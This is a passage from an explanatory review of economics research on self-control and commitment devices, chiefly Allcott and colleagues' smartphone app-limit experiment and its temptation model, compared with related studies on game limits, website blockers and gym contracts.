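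But the size of the premium depends on how carefully people thought about the offer. Just before the list of choices, the researchers asked participants to choose between the bonus and a payment equal to their expected earnings from it. Someone who valued the bonus at those earnings, about $3 a day, and forgot about the lost enjoyment would show a premium of roughly $1.10 even without a self-control problem. That is most of the average premium, although it doesn't explain why people who said they wanted the incentive had a higher premium.

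### Forecasts

The control group used the six apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of about 4 per cent. They underestimated their use in every survey, even though it was fairly steady and the researchers had just told them their past use. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as slight naivety about self-control.

Individual forecasts were much less accurate. Among participants offered the smaller reward, forecasts missed by about 35 minutes on average. The net error was only 6 minutes because large overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out. That error does not have to come from naivety about present bias. The optimists that Breig and colleagues described, who keep expecting easier days, would make the same mistake. In the spring of 2020, for example, many people may have expected to be out of the house again sooner than they were.

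Participants were good at predicting the effect of the bonus. They expected it to reduce their use by 52 minutes a day, and the actual reduction was 56 minutes. But they underestimated the effect of the limits. Three weeks after the limits became available, people who had them predicted only about 10 minutes a day less use over the next three weeks than people who didn't, but the true difference was 22 minutes. So it seems unlikely that they kept the limits because they overestimated what limits could do.

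### The temptation model

To estimate self-control problems from these results, Allcott and colleagues use a model closely related to the β model. A person judges in advance that an hour of use is worth a certain amount, but in the moment acts as if it were worth γ (gamma) dollars more. Here γ is called temptation, and γ̃ is the temptation the person expects to feel. A fully naive person has γ̃ = 0, and a fully sophisticated one has γ̃ = γ.

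In the scrolling example, a user with β = 0.6 counts 15 units of harm as 9 when the evening comes, so they act as if scrolling were worth 6 units more than they thought the day before. If they believe their β is 0.8, they expect a difference of only 3 units.

The model adds habit. Each three-week period of use, x, builds up a habit stock, s, and a share ρ of the total carries over into the next period:

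sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

A person's wellbeing from use in one period, judged in advance, is

u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

Here ξ measures how much the person likes the apps and p is the price of an hour, which is zero without the bonus and $2.50 with it. The number η is negative and determines how quickly further hours lose their value. The habit stock makes use more attractive through ζ, and φ is whatever effect the habit has on wellbeing directly. In the moment, the person adds γx to this and chooses

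x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ) / (−η)

This simple version assumes that people pay no attention to how using the apps today strengthens their habit tomorrow. The wait before the bonus provided a test of that assumption. People who knew the bonus was coming could have started cutting back early to weaken their habit and make the money easier to earn. In the second half of the wait they used the apps only 2 minutes a day less than other participants, about 12 per cent of the reduction that the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. Yet in the surveys they correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about habit formation but ignore it when they decide what to do.

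Each result of the experiment then determines one part of the model.

| Measurement | Result, in minutes a day | What it implies in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the bonus while it ran | −55.9 | η = −2.50 ÷ (55.9/60) = −2.68 |
| Effect of the bonus in the two periods after it ended | −19.2, then −12.3 | ρ = 0.30, and each unit of habit stock adds 1.15 units of use |
| Effect of the limits in their first three weeks | −24.3 | γ = 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour |
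| Control group's use beyond its forecast | 6.1 | γ − γ̃ = 2.68 × 6.13/60 = $0.27 an hour |

The bonus is needed to express temptation in dollars. It shows how much use falls when an hour costs $2.50, and the model assumes that smaller charges have proportionate effects. A charge of $1.09 an hour would therefore have reduced use by 24.3 minutes, the same reduction as the limits produced, so temptation must be worth $1.09 an hour. Believed temptation is then about $0.82 an hour, so participants underestimated their temptation by 25 per cent.

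Willingness to pay provides a check on the estimate of temptation, γ. The $4.20 that participants would pay for the limits implies a temptation of $1.41 an hour, and the behavior change premium implies $1.61. Both are higher than the estimate from the limits' effect on phone use, but of similar size.

The main estimate treats all the use that the limits removed as use people did not want in advance. The model assumes that people know beforehand what an hour on the phone will be worth to them. The limits probably blocked some use that people would have approved of the day before, and the model counts this as temptation. The estimate also misses some temptation, because people who extended their limits were presumably still giving in to it.

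### From 22 minutes to 48

The calculation starts from the 24.3 minutes of the first three weeks, before habits had time to change, rather than the 22-minute average over all 12 weeks. It then estimates how much people would use the apps if temptation disappeared for good and their habits adjusted.

When use is constant, the habit stock settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43, times use. Each unit of stock adds 1.15 units of use, so every minute of daily use sustains about another 0.49 minutes through habit. Removing 24.3 minutes therefore eventually removes about 12 more, which removes another 6, and so on. The total is

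24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

or 31 per cent of the original 153. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 34 to 75 minutes, which is 22 to 49 per cent of use. If the calculation had started from the 12-week average instead, the result would have been about 43 minutes, or 28 per cent.

Accounting for habit thus doubles the estimate. The evidence for habit comes from the bonus, and the results for the limits show no sign of it. If the limits had been weakening people's habits, their effect should have grown over time, but it shrank. The model's estimates imply that it should have reached about 33 minutes in the second three-week period and 41 minutes in the fourth.

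Allcott and colleagues call this an important tension and offer two explanations. Habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, which would have hidden the growing effect. If the second explanation is right, the 31 per cent may still be a fair estimate of what would happen without temptation. If the first is right, the doubling is unjustified and the estimate falls to 24 minutes, or 16 per cent. The shift to other apps makes the first explanation somewhat plausible, since people who swap Facebook for a game may keep the habit of picking up the phone.

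The calculation also assumes that the limits removed temptation completely, but survey answers suggest they removed only 38.5 per cent of it. Looking back on the first three weeks, people with limits said they would ideally have used their phones 9.5 per cent less, compared with 15 per cent for people without limits. Putting the 38.5 per cent figure into the model raises the long-run effect to 123 minutes a day, or 80 per cent of use. It is hard to believe that people would want so large a reduction, when at the start of the study they wanted to cut their total phone use by 19 per cent on average.

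The appendix gives 19 estimates under different assumptions, ranging from 43 to 127 minutes. Because most are higher than the main estimate of 48 minutes, Allcott and colleagues call it relatively conservative. But all 19 include the amplification through habit, so comparing them can't show whether it should be included. The model also leaves out users' influence on one another. If one person's posting draws in their friends, self-control problems would add more to total use than the model predicts.

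### Differences between users and the cost of overuse

The effect of temptation varies widely around the average of 48 minutes. The 2022 article estimates that temptation adds less than 10 minutes a day for 26 per cent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. In the 2026 brief, these shares are 22 and 13 per cent, and 32 per cent of people overuse by more than an hour.

These estimates rely on how strict each person's limits were. Allcott and colleagues found that people with stricter limits reduced their use more, and inferred that these people faced more temptation. But someone whose days are all alike may also set a strict limit, as Amador and colleagues' theory implies, so the estimates for individuals are less certain than the average.

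The estimated cost to each person is small. Judged by what people want in advance, an hour of overuse does between $0 and $1.09 of harm, or about $0.55 on average. At 24.3 minutes of overuse a day, that comes to $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Across 240 million American social media users, the total is $19.2 billion a year. The 2026 brief puts it at $20.3 billion because it counts 254 million users. The brief also cites estimates that single platforms give American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, so it does not conclude that social media makes people worse off overall.

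The loss is so low because the time at stake is worth little either way, since people gave up 39 per cent of their use for $2.50 an hour. Allcott and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why so few people use commercial self-control tools. A little hassle is enough to put people off a limit that saves them 22 cents a day.

They also point out that the loss of $4.62 is close to the $4.20 that participants would pay for the limits. The match is partly a coincidence. Willingness to pay depends on the temptation people expect, which the model puts at about $0.82 an hour. Someone who expects that much temptation predicts about 18 minutes of overuse a day and should pay only around $2.50 for three weeks of limits. Participants were willing to pay more than that, perhaps because they were more aware of their temptation than the model assumes or because they valued the limits for other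 reasons.

The estimate of the loss is also incomplete, because the experiment could not measure φ, the direct effect of habit on wellbeing. If people used their phones less for a longer period, they might have more peace of mind, or they might miss contact with friends and family.

### Effects on wellbeing

If limits help people do what they really want, people should be more satisfied after using them. Participants with limits reported fewer signs of phone addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended. The gap between their ideal and actual use shrank by about 5 percentage points. They also became more likely to say that their phone made their life better. The bonus group did not, although the bonus reduced use by more than twice as much as the limits did. Perhaps people with limits valued the sense of control.

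General wellbeing hardly changed. The limits improved a seven-question index of wellbeing by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The bonus improved it by 0.09, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. Neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The study measured at most six weeks of reduced use, so it could have missed slower changes. But the improvements are clearest on questions about phone use, and people who had just tried to cut back might have felt they ought to report success.

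### Who took part, and when

The participants were younger than the average American adult, with an average age of 34, and 67 per cent had a college degree, compared with 30 per cent of the population. After reweighting the sample to look more like the country, Allcott and colleagues estimate that temptation adds 52 minutes a day instead of 48. But reweighting can't correct for differences they did not measure. Fewer than half of the eligible people agreed to take part, and those willing to let an app record their phone use may have been unusually keen to understand or change it.

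The researchers also excluded people who said they already used another app to limit their phone use, about 5 per cent of those who finished the first survey. These people had shown demand for limits without encouragement, so excluding them probably lowered the measured demand a little. By comparison, when the researchers offered limits to the others and helped them with the set-up, 89 per cent used them.

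The guided set-up probably explains much of that contrast. Allcott and colleagues expect that limits without guidance would have had a smaller effect. In the 2026 brief, they therefore suggest that governments could require platforms and phone makers either to prompt people regularly to consider a limit or to set a default limit that people can change. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026), Song asked at the launch of the brief how to address self-control problems while preserving users' agency.

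The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 78 per cent of participants had more free time than usual and 88 per cent used their phones more. To see whether this had affected self-control, the researchers also asked about 2019. Participants recalled wanting to cut their phone use by more in 2019, which suggests that self-control problems were smaller during the pandemic. But they also recalled that their phones had improved their lives more in 2019, which suggests that the problems were larger during the pandemic. The effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic developed, so lockdown alone probably doesn't explain it.

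According to the 2026 brief, short videos have also become far more popular since then and may be among the most engaging features of social media platforms. The brief still interprets the payments for limits as evidence that people expect to have trouble following through. But it says limits are most useful to people who know they have a problem and are motivated to deal with it, and it recommends teaching others how platforms capture their attention.

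### Could the take-up be error or politeness?

Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment raised the possibility that people accept commitments by mistake or to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why this is less likely to explain their own results.

They first point out that the gym's customers made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. This is a good answer to the objection that participants were confused, since people whose apps kept closing had plenty of chances to learn what a limit does. Random mistakes are also an unlikely explanation, because they push take-up of a yes-or-no offer towards 50 per cent, and take-up here was 78 per cent. Mistakes could matter more here than in a single choice, though, since one binding limit on any app was enough to count. Persistence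 is weaker evidence against politeness or inertia, because a limit stayed in place until the user changed it. Someone who had set one to please the researchers could keep it by doing nothing.

Their second reply is that the bonus, which Carrera and colleagues' preferred method uses, implies even greater awareness of self-control problems than the limits do. An advantage of this method is that if some people overvalue the bonus and others undervalue it, their errors cancel out in the average. But averaging can't remove an error that most people share, such as forgetting to subtract the enjoyment they will lose.

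The last reply is that people who set strict limits also showed other signs of perceiving a self-control problem, a pattern missing from the gym data. Allcott and colleagues call these correlations strong, but most of those in the appendix are modest. The strictness of a person's limits correlated at 0.47 with their behavior change premium (1 would be a perfect correlation), 0.24 with their phone addiction score and 0.20 with their willingness to pay for the limits. The premium had almost no correlation (0.03) with stated interest in limits.

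Pure noise would not produce even modest correlations. A desire to please the researchers might produce them, if people who said they used their phones too much then felt obliged to act on it. But the limits also improved survey answers two to three times as much for people who started with more interest in cutting back or more signs of addiction. If everyone had been trying equally hard to please the researchers, the improvement should have been about equal.

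## Experiments with optional limits on games, websites and phones

When Allcott and colleagues offered people limits and guided them through the set-up, 89 per cent used one. Other researchers have offered limits on games, websites and whole phones with less help, and between 25 and 70 per cent of people tried them. Far fewer used them steadily.

### Players who limit their own gaming

Acland and Chow (2018), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, gave players of an online game voluntary tools for limiting their play. About 25 per cent of players used them. Before the offer, these players had played for longer and more often than the rest, as one would expect if heavy players have a self-control problem and know it. However, heavy play isn't necessarily excessive, and people who log in often also have more chances to notice and try a new feature.

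The median user of the tools had them on about 60 per cent of the time. Players may have left the limit off when they had a good reason to play on, which is sensible if some evenings are more valuable than others. But the usage figures are also consistent with players leaving it off when they were most tempted, which would defeat its purpose.

Offering the tools shortened sessions by 2.8 per cent and made them 6.1 per cent less frequent. These averages include the three quarters of players who never used a limit. If the offer didn't affect those players, it shortened the other players' sessions by up to about 11 per cent and reduced their frequency by up to 24 per cent.

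The offer also led people to keep playing for 5.5 per cent more weeks. Acland and Chow think their results fit two explanations. One is that some players know they play more than they would like and want help to stop. This could account for the extra weeks if, without a limit, these players could only be sure of cutting back by quitting the game. The other is that limits make the game more rewarding, so players stay involved for longer. Someone who stops before they are tired or late for bed may enjoy the game more.

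Both explanations could be true, but they imply different things about self-awareness. A player who keeps a limit instead of quitting must expect to overplay without it, whereas one who finds the game more fun with a limit may have switched it on out of curiosity and discovered the benefit afterwards.

Together, the three effects imply that total play fell by only about 4 per cent, because the extra weeks made up for more than half of the lost time. A company that earns money from playing time would still lose a little, which may be why Acland and Chow suggest that governments reward companies for offering limits or require them to. In *The impact of behavioral design and users’ choice on smartphone app usage*, Timko and Adena (2026) found that design features meant to influence behavior doubled the time people spent on an app. When users could easily adjust these features, they spent less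 time on the app but were willing to pay more for it. This gives a company that charges for its app more reason to offer such control than one that sells advertising.

### Chosen and imposed blocks at work

If people know they have a self-control problem, they should choose roughly the restrictions that help them. Marotta and Acquisti (2017) tested this in *Online Distractions, Website Blockers, and Economic Productivity* by comparing workers who could choose their own restrictions with workers who could not. They recruited 455 people who did small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. All of them installed Freedom, a website-blocking app, on their laptops and iPhones.

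After two weeks of normal work, the researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups for another two weeks. For one group, the app blocked nothing. For another, it blocked Facebook and YouTube for six hours every weekday, and the workers could not change the settings. The last group could choose which sites to block, if any, and for how long.

In its first week, the imposed block raised hourly earnings by about 24 per cent compared with the group whose app did nothing. Workers with the imposed block also made about 40 per cent fewer mistakes in a proofreading test the week after. The workers who chose their own settings did not improve significantly on either measure.

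About 70 per cent of the workers with a choice used the blocker at least once, but these users averaged only 1.5 hours a day with it on. Around one in ten of them scheduled recurring sessions. Any of them could have copied the schedule imposed on the other group and, judging by that group's results, earned considerably more per hour. Marotta and Acquisti conclude that these workers failed to commit themselves effectively. If so, they undercommitted, which the 70 per cent take-up alone does not reveal.

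The workers' comments suggest two reasons. Some could not decide which sites to block. Others kept their sessions short so that they would not lose their favorite sites for too long. Present bias could explain the short sessions, since the workers could start a block immediately, whereas Allcott and colleagues' participants always had to choose their limits in advance.

But higher earnings don't prove that a stricter block would have made the workers better off. The imposed block raised earnings by about 80 cents an hour, and some people may value access to Facebook during a dull working day more than that.

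The difference between the two groups is also less certain than it looks. Marotta and Acquisti estimate that hourly earnings rose by about 7 per cent among workers who chose their own settings, but the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or as large as that of the imposed block. These workers, including those who never used the blocker, blocked sites for an average of about one hour a day, compared with six in the imposed group. Even if each hour of blocking had helped them as much as it helped the imposed group, their earnings would have risen by only about 4 per cent, too little for the experiment to detect.

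More blocking is not always better. In Marotta and Acquisti's data, the imposed block was less helpful to workers who were more involved with social media and other technology, and it may have harmed the most involved. *Less Is Not Always More*, a later four-week experiment with 217 Americans, found that blocking social media completely could reduce the time people spent working, while blocking it partially increased that time. Introducing the restrictions gradually also worked better than imposing them all at once. A worker may therefore have good reason to choose a mild block.

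In another trial, Sachdeva, Somasundaram and Sharma (2026), in *Self-selected goals outperform assigned goals in reducing mobile phone usage*, studied 149 students and employees at an educational institution in India. People in one group chose a target of reducing their daily phone use by 10, 20 or 30 per cent, while the researchers set the targets for another group. The average difficulty of the targets and the payments for meeting them were the same in both groups. Over five weeks, phone use fell further among those who had chosen their own target.

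This is consistent with Marotta and Acquisti's result, because the two trials offered different choices. The Indian participants had to have a target, with money at stake, but could choose how much to cut back, while the online workers could choose to do nothing. People may know fairly well how much they can cut back and still fail to set up a restriction unless something prompts them to.

### Forecasts, trackers and lenient limits

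People who fail to restrict themselves may not realise how much they are going to use their phones. In *Self Control and Smartphone Use* (2021), Hoong found that participants spent more time on social media than they wanted to, and more than they predicted. They were partially naive, so they had some reason to want a limit but underestimated how much they needed it. Hoong encouraged people to adopt soft limits, such as those in the iPhone's Screen Time settings, and these helped reduce their use even though people could dismiss them.

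People who know more about their screen time do not always reduce it. *Your Screen Time App Is Keeping Track* reports a field study of 242 people in which tracking screen time made them more aware of their use but was less likely to reduce it. In an online experiment with 139 people, participants preferred apps that track use over apps that block it or nudge people to stop, although they rated tracking as less effective. This was especially true of those most dependent on their phones.

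A heavy user who turns down a blocker while admitting that it would work better understands what it does. They may want the flexibility to use their phone when it matters, or they may not want to cut back as far as a blocker would make them. In Acland and Chow's game, by contrast, heavier players were more likely to accept limits. This may be because the players could choose only between limits and nothing, while the phone users could choose a tracker, which let them do something about their screen time without giving anything up.

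A lenient limit can also increase use. The Techno Sapiens newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes ten experiments in which people who set themselves a time limit often spent longer online than people without one. Some of the experiments involved browsing Pinterest, a website for collecting images. Participants with a limit seemed to treat it as a budget, feeling free to use the time they had set aside and feeling better about each extra minute until they reached the limit. Very low limits did not increase use.

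This may help explain why limits worked in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, where the average user set limits well below their earlier use. Someone who sets a two-hour limit on an app they use for 90 minutes a day might use it more, yet the limit would seem to be working because they would never need to override it.

### Volunteers who agreed to a two-week block

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a much stricter limit. They recruited 467 American and Canadian iPhone users who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on other devices. The researchers gave them free access to Freedom, the app Marotta and Acquisti used, including a locked mode that prevents users from switching off a block within the app.

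On a seven-point scale of motivation to reduce their phone use, 83 per cent of the volunteers chose 5 or higher, and 79 per cent felt highly capable of reducing it. Yet only 266 of the 467 (57 per cent) set up the block, and only 119 (25.5 per cent) complied with it. Castelo and colleagues describe compliance in one place as having the block active on at least 10 of the 14 days, and in another as disabling it fewer than five times.

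Volunteers who did not keep the block were not necessarily naive, even though most volunteers had thought they could cut back. Someone can reasonably feel capable of using their phone less and still be unable to manage for two weeks without maps or email. Some may also have agreed to the block mainly for the money. Americans could earn $80 in cash and gift cards for answering three surveys, and the researchers told participants that payment did not depend on keeping the block.

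Present bias could have caused people to drop out at two points. Agreeing in a survey takes no effort, but installing the app is the kind of chore that people put off, and about 42 per cent of the volunteers never signed up for it. Once the block was running, people lost internet access immediately, while any improvement in mood or concentration took time. More than half of those who set up the block then failed to comply.

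Even so, phone use fell a great deal. The researchers assigned about half of the participants to start the block immediately and the rest to start two weeks later. Average screen time in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, while the group still waiting averaged 322. After the block ended, the first group's use rose to 265 minutes. These figures cover only people who completed the surveys, and they may have tried harder than those who dropped out. But fewer than two in five of those who completed all three surveys met the standard for compliance, so many of the others must have used the block part of the time. Participants also reported better mental health and wellbeing, and did better on a test of sustained attention.

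Castelo and colleagues suggest that people might find a less restrictive block easier to keep. Ward, one of the researchers, proposes in McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* that employers offer blocking apps and perhaps let workers vote on them. One advantage of a vote over leaving each worker to opt in is that someone who would never get around to installing a blocker might still vote for one that applied to everybody.

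### Rewards for leaving the phone alone

Another way to increase take-up is to reward people. *From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell, 2023) studied Pocket Points, an app that gives students points for not using their phones in class. Students open the app in a university building, lock their phones and earn points for every minute the phones stay locked. They can also commit to a period of at least ten minutes and earn a larger lump sum of points if they last until the end. They can unlock their phones at any time and lose only points, which they exchange for discounts at shops.

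In 2017, the researchers recruited 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University and asked 497 of them, chosen at random, to download the app. Of these, 265 (53 per cent) used it at least once. Many already knew the app, however, and take-up among students who had not used it before was about 43 per cent. The request raised the share of students who used the app more than once a week by only 13 percentage points.

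Pocket Points is an impure commitment, meaning it offers a benefit besides the restriction. A student who never looks at their phone in class doesn't need a commitment device, but can still collect the discounts. Using the app is therefore weak evidence that a student expects to be distracted.

The students' characteristics support this interpretation. Those who said their phones distracted them in class or while studying were no more likely to use the app than other students. Students taking more courses, who could therefore earn more points, were more likely to use it. Impatient students were less likely to use it, making up about 11 per cent of users and 17 per cent of non-users. That would make sense if students used the app mainly for the discounts, because they give up their phones now and get the discounts later.

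Students whom the researchers asked to download the app reported being slightly less distracted by their phones in class, by 0.13 standard deviations. They also spent less time studying on campus. The 2023 draft presented the app as the first commercial commitment device shown to help students with self-control, and found some evidence of better grades. In the 2025 version, Aksoy and colleagues added "Incentives" to the title, said the app was "marketed as" a soft commitment device, and reported a statistically insignificant improvement in grades.

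### Why take-up varies

The table compares the experiments that give a figure for take-up.

| Study | People offered the limit | Restriction | Take-up | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acland and Chow | Players of an online game | Voluntary limits on play | About 25% | Sessions 2.8% shorter and 6.1% less frequent |
| Marotta and Acquisti | 152 online workers | Website blocker with sites and hours of their choice | About 70% at least once | No significant change in earnings |
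| Castelo and colleagues | 467 volunteers, mostly keen to cut back | Two-week block of all mobile internet | 57% set it up; 25.5% complied | Screen time fell by about half while the block was on |
| Aksoy and colleagues | 497 students | Soft lock with rewards | 53% at least once | Slightly less distraction in class |
| Allcott and colleagues | About 1,160 Android users | Daily app limits, which most people could extend | 89% at some point; 78% in the last three weeks | Use of six apps fell by 16% |

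Some of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. The 70 per cent includes every worker who tried Freedom, even once, while the 25.5 per cent includes only volunteers who kept the internet blocked for most of two weeks.

Measured demand also depends on when the researchers started counting participants. Allcott and colleagues' participants and Marotta and Acquisti's workers had installed the necessary app before they could set limits, so anyone unwilling to install it had already dropped out. Castelo and colleagues counted everyone who agreed to the block, including those who never signed up for the app. Of the 272 people who did sign up, 98 per cent set up the block.

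The strictness of the block probably explains much of the low compliance in Castelo and colleagues' trial. Participants had to give up all mobile internet use, including useful services, for two weeks. Allcott and colleagues' participants could restrict Facebook without losing access to maps, and could change their limits from one day to the next. A self-aware person could easily accept app limits but reject a total block.

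None of these experiments charged people for using the limits, so their take-up figures cannot show how many people would pay for one. Many of Allcott and colleagues' participants used limits they would not have paid to keep. Students received discounts for using Pocket Points, in effect a negative price, yet only about half of those asked to download it took it up.

Guidance may matter more than price when limits are free. Allcott and colleagues' participants were guided through the set-up, whereas Marotta and Acquisti's workers had to work out for themselves what to block, and some said they couldn't decide.

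Recruitment has a less predictable effect. Castelo and colleagues' volunteers knew they were joining a study of smartphones and wellbeing, and most were eager to cut back, but few kept the block. Allcott and colleagues' advertisements did not mention phones, yet most of their participants used limits. Prior motivation evidently did not make up for a restriction that was hard to live with. Acland and Chow offered limits to people already playing a game, so their figure of 25 per cent is probably the closest of these to what people would do without a researcher's encouragement.

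## Tests of whether the people who choose commitment are those who need it

Take-up alone doesn't show whether the people who chose limits were the ones with self-control problems. Checking this requires a measure of each person's self-control that doesn't depend on their choice. Researchers have built such measures mainly for work, exercise and saving. The studies of work are the only ones in which people with bigger self-control problems clearly seem keener to commit.

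### People who put off work

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found in *Working Over Time* (2013; final version 2015) that people who had put off more work were later more likely to choose commitment.

The participants came from a pool of volunteers at the University of California, Berkeley. Over several weeks they did two tedious jobs, copying rows of blurry Greek letters and clearing lines in Tetris. A single task took a little under a minute. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in the seventh week, regardless of when they did the work, so their only decision was when to do it. The analysis covers 80 people.

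In week 1, participants divided tasks between week 2 and week 3. In week 2, on the day the first batch was due, they divided them again. They did this at several exchange rates, so that postponing one task added between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks to week 3. A lottery then picked one decision to carry out, with a 90% chance that it came from week 2.

In advance, people assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. When the day came, they assigned 24.1, or 9 per cent fewer, which implies a β of about 0.89. The same people showed hardly any present bias when they divided money between dates (β was about 0.97). Those who were biased about money were not the ones who were biased about work, so a questionnaire about money would have been a poor guide to who put off work.

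Participants repeated the procedure in week 4, but could now reverse the lottery's odds, giving the plan they made in advance a nine in ten chance of counting. When this was free, 47 of the 80 (59 per cent) chose it. In week 2, these people had cut their work for the day by 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 among those who preferred to stay flexible, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Because the work came before the offer, choosing commitment cannot have caused the difference. Augenblick and colleagues also argue that other reasons for changing a plan would not produce this link with commitment.

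Few people would pay for either option, however. When commitment cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred flexibility, and when flexibility cost 25 cents, 90 per cent preferred commitment. Refusing to pay for commitment may have been sensible, because the people who committed had put off about three minutes of work by one week, and preventing that may not be worth 25 cents.

Carrera and colleagues offer another possible reason. If people see almost no value in a commitment and make small errors in judging that value, many will accept it when it is free but refuse to pay anything for it. The 59 per cent may include many of these people. Random errors wouldn't explain why the two groups had behaved differently two weeks earlier, though, because they would make the groups look more alike. The true link may therefore be stronger than the one in the data.

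The experiment may also have understated present bias. Each decision in week 2 had only about a 9 per cent chance of taking effect, so participants were unlikely to have to work that day. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far more present bias when a decision was certain to take effect.

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, found a similar link among paid workers. They offered contracts that cut a worker's pay for low output and paid nothing extra for high output. Many workers chose one anyway, and output rose. Workers also put in more effort as payday approached, as present-biased people would when the reward is near. The contracts raised output most among the workers whose effort increased most before payday. This correlation grew as workers gained experience, perhaps because they learned how much help they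 needed.

### Measuring awareness without a commitment

Carrera and colleagues tested the same idea at a gym. To measure how aware people were of their self-control problems without offering them a commitment, they used the behavior change premium, which Allcott and colleagues later applied to phones.

Suppose a gym member expects to go 8 times in the next four weeks, or 9 times if she gets a bonus of $1 per visit. The bonus would pay her $8 for visits she would have made anyway and $1 for a ninth visit, which takes effort she would otherwise have avoided. If she is time-consistent, that effort outweighs the benefits of the visit by between $0 and $1, since otherwise she would either have gone without the bonus or stayed at home despite it. On average, the ninth visit with its bonus is therefore worth about 50 cents to her, and the whole bonus about $8.50.

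If she would pay $10.50 for the bonus, the extra $2 is her behavior change premium. It shows she values the additional visit for its own sake and doubts she would make it without the bonus. Since she expects the bonus to add one visit, the premium is $2 per added visit.

The premium also indicates how present-biased she thinks she is. Suppose a visit brings later benefits worth b, and the gym pays a bonus of p, also later. She expects to go whenever the effort that day is below β̃(b + p), but in advance she would like to go whenever it is below b + p. A visit that she only just makes therefore takes effort worth β̃(b + p) and brings b + p. Her gain from it is

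premium per added visit = (1 − β̃)(b + p)

where p is the midpoint between the old bonus and the new one. If the later benefits are worth $9.50 and the bonus rises from nothing to $1, b + p is $10. A premium of $2 then implies that β̃ is 0.8. Someone who believes that she has no present bias has a premium of zero.

Carrera and colleagues recruited members of a fitness center in the American Midwest between October 2015 and March 2016, and analysed 1,248 of them. In an online survey, each member forecast how often they would go in the following four weeks under bonuses ranging from $1 to $12 per visit, and used a slider to state how much money they would accept instead of each bonus. The researchers then gave some members a bonus and counted visits from membership card swipes. They did not pay for accurate forecasts, because a self-aware member could have used such a payment as a commitment,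 forecasting a high number of visits to create a reason to make them.

Without a bonus, members expected to go 11.5 times but went 7.2 times. With a bonus of $7 per visit, they expected to go 17.7 times but went 13.3 times. They were too optimistic, but their willingness to pay a premium for the bonuses suggests that they knew about part of the problem. The premium averaged $3.00 per added visit, or $1.78 if the smallest bonus is left out.

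The lower figure is more trustworthy. Even members who did not expect the $1 bonus to change how often they went were willing to pay extra for it, so they may have liked the idea of any reward or wanted to please the researchers. For increases beyond $1, the average premium among members who expected no change in their visits was close to zero, as it should be under the theory.

The premium also rose with other signs of awareness. A member who wanted to go much more often than they expected to is probably aware of a self-control problem. When that gap was one standard deviation larger, the premium was 68 cents higher, compared with an average premium of $1.17 on the same scale.

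### Contracts to go more and contracts to go less

The same members could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. Members who expected no trouble with self-control could only lose by choosing the conditional $80, since they could take the certain money and go just as often. Yet 64 per cent of members chose the conditional $80 when it required 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12 and 32 per cent when it required 16. On the usual interpretation, about half of them knew that they needed an incentive to go.

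Carrera and colleagues also offered the opposite contracts, which paid the $80 only to members who stayed below a threshold number of visits. Between 27 and 34 per cent of members accepted these. A few people may want to exercise less, but nearly half of those who chose a contract for more visits also chose the opposite contract at the same threshold. At 12 visits, about one member in four accepted both, though it makes little sense to want a penalty for going fewer than 12 times and another for going 12 times or more.

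People who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other. If the two kinds had attracted people with opposite problems, the correlation should have been negative. The theory of noisy take-up predicts a positive correlation, but one could also arise because some people tend to say yes to offers.

Members had not simply misread the question. Those who expected to make many visits thought they were likely to fulfil a contract for more visits and unlikely to fulfil one for fewer, even if they accepted both. About 95 per cent of members answered two arithmetic questions correctly, a higher share than in the general population. Excluding the few who failed checks of attention or understanding lowered demand for the "fewer" contracts only from 31 to 30 per cent.

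But the members had little reason to think hard about these contracts. A lottery picked one of each member's answers to carry out, and the researchers weighted it so heavily towards a few other questions that it almost never picked an answer about these contracts. The researchers had told members that smaller amounts were more likely to come up. Someone choosing a limit that will close their apps the next day probably takes more care.

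The errors matter more because self-aware people were hardly more likely than others to choose the contracts. A member whose premium was one standard deviation higher was only about 2 percentage points more likely to accept a contract for more visits. The premium is a noisy measure for any one person, since a member's premiums for two different bonuses correlated at just 0.17. But averaging over several bonuses removes some of the noise, and a rough correction for the rest would raise the 2 points only to about 3.

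Members who accepted a contract for more visits and refused the one for fewer, and so did not contradict themselves, did not have higher premiums either. Members who overestimated their future visits the most were more likely to accept the contract for more visits, so some of the demand came from people who thought the target would be easy.

### More awareness, less demand

The gym experiment also tested what happens when people become more aware of their bias. Before the survey questions, half of the members saw a graph of their visits over the previous twenty weeks. In the first round, the graph did not change their forecasts. In later rounds, the researchers also asked members to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week.

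With these additions, the information made members less optimistic. The premium averaged 66 cents among members who had not seen the information, and seeing it raised the premium by $1.36, so members became more willing to pay to change their own behavior. But they became 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract for more visits, presumably because they now expected to miss the target more often and lose the $80.

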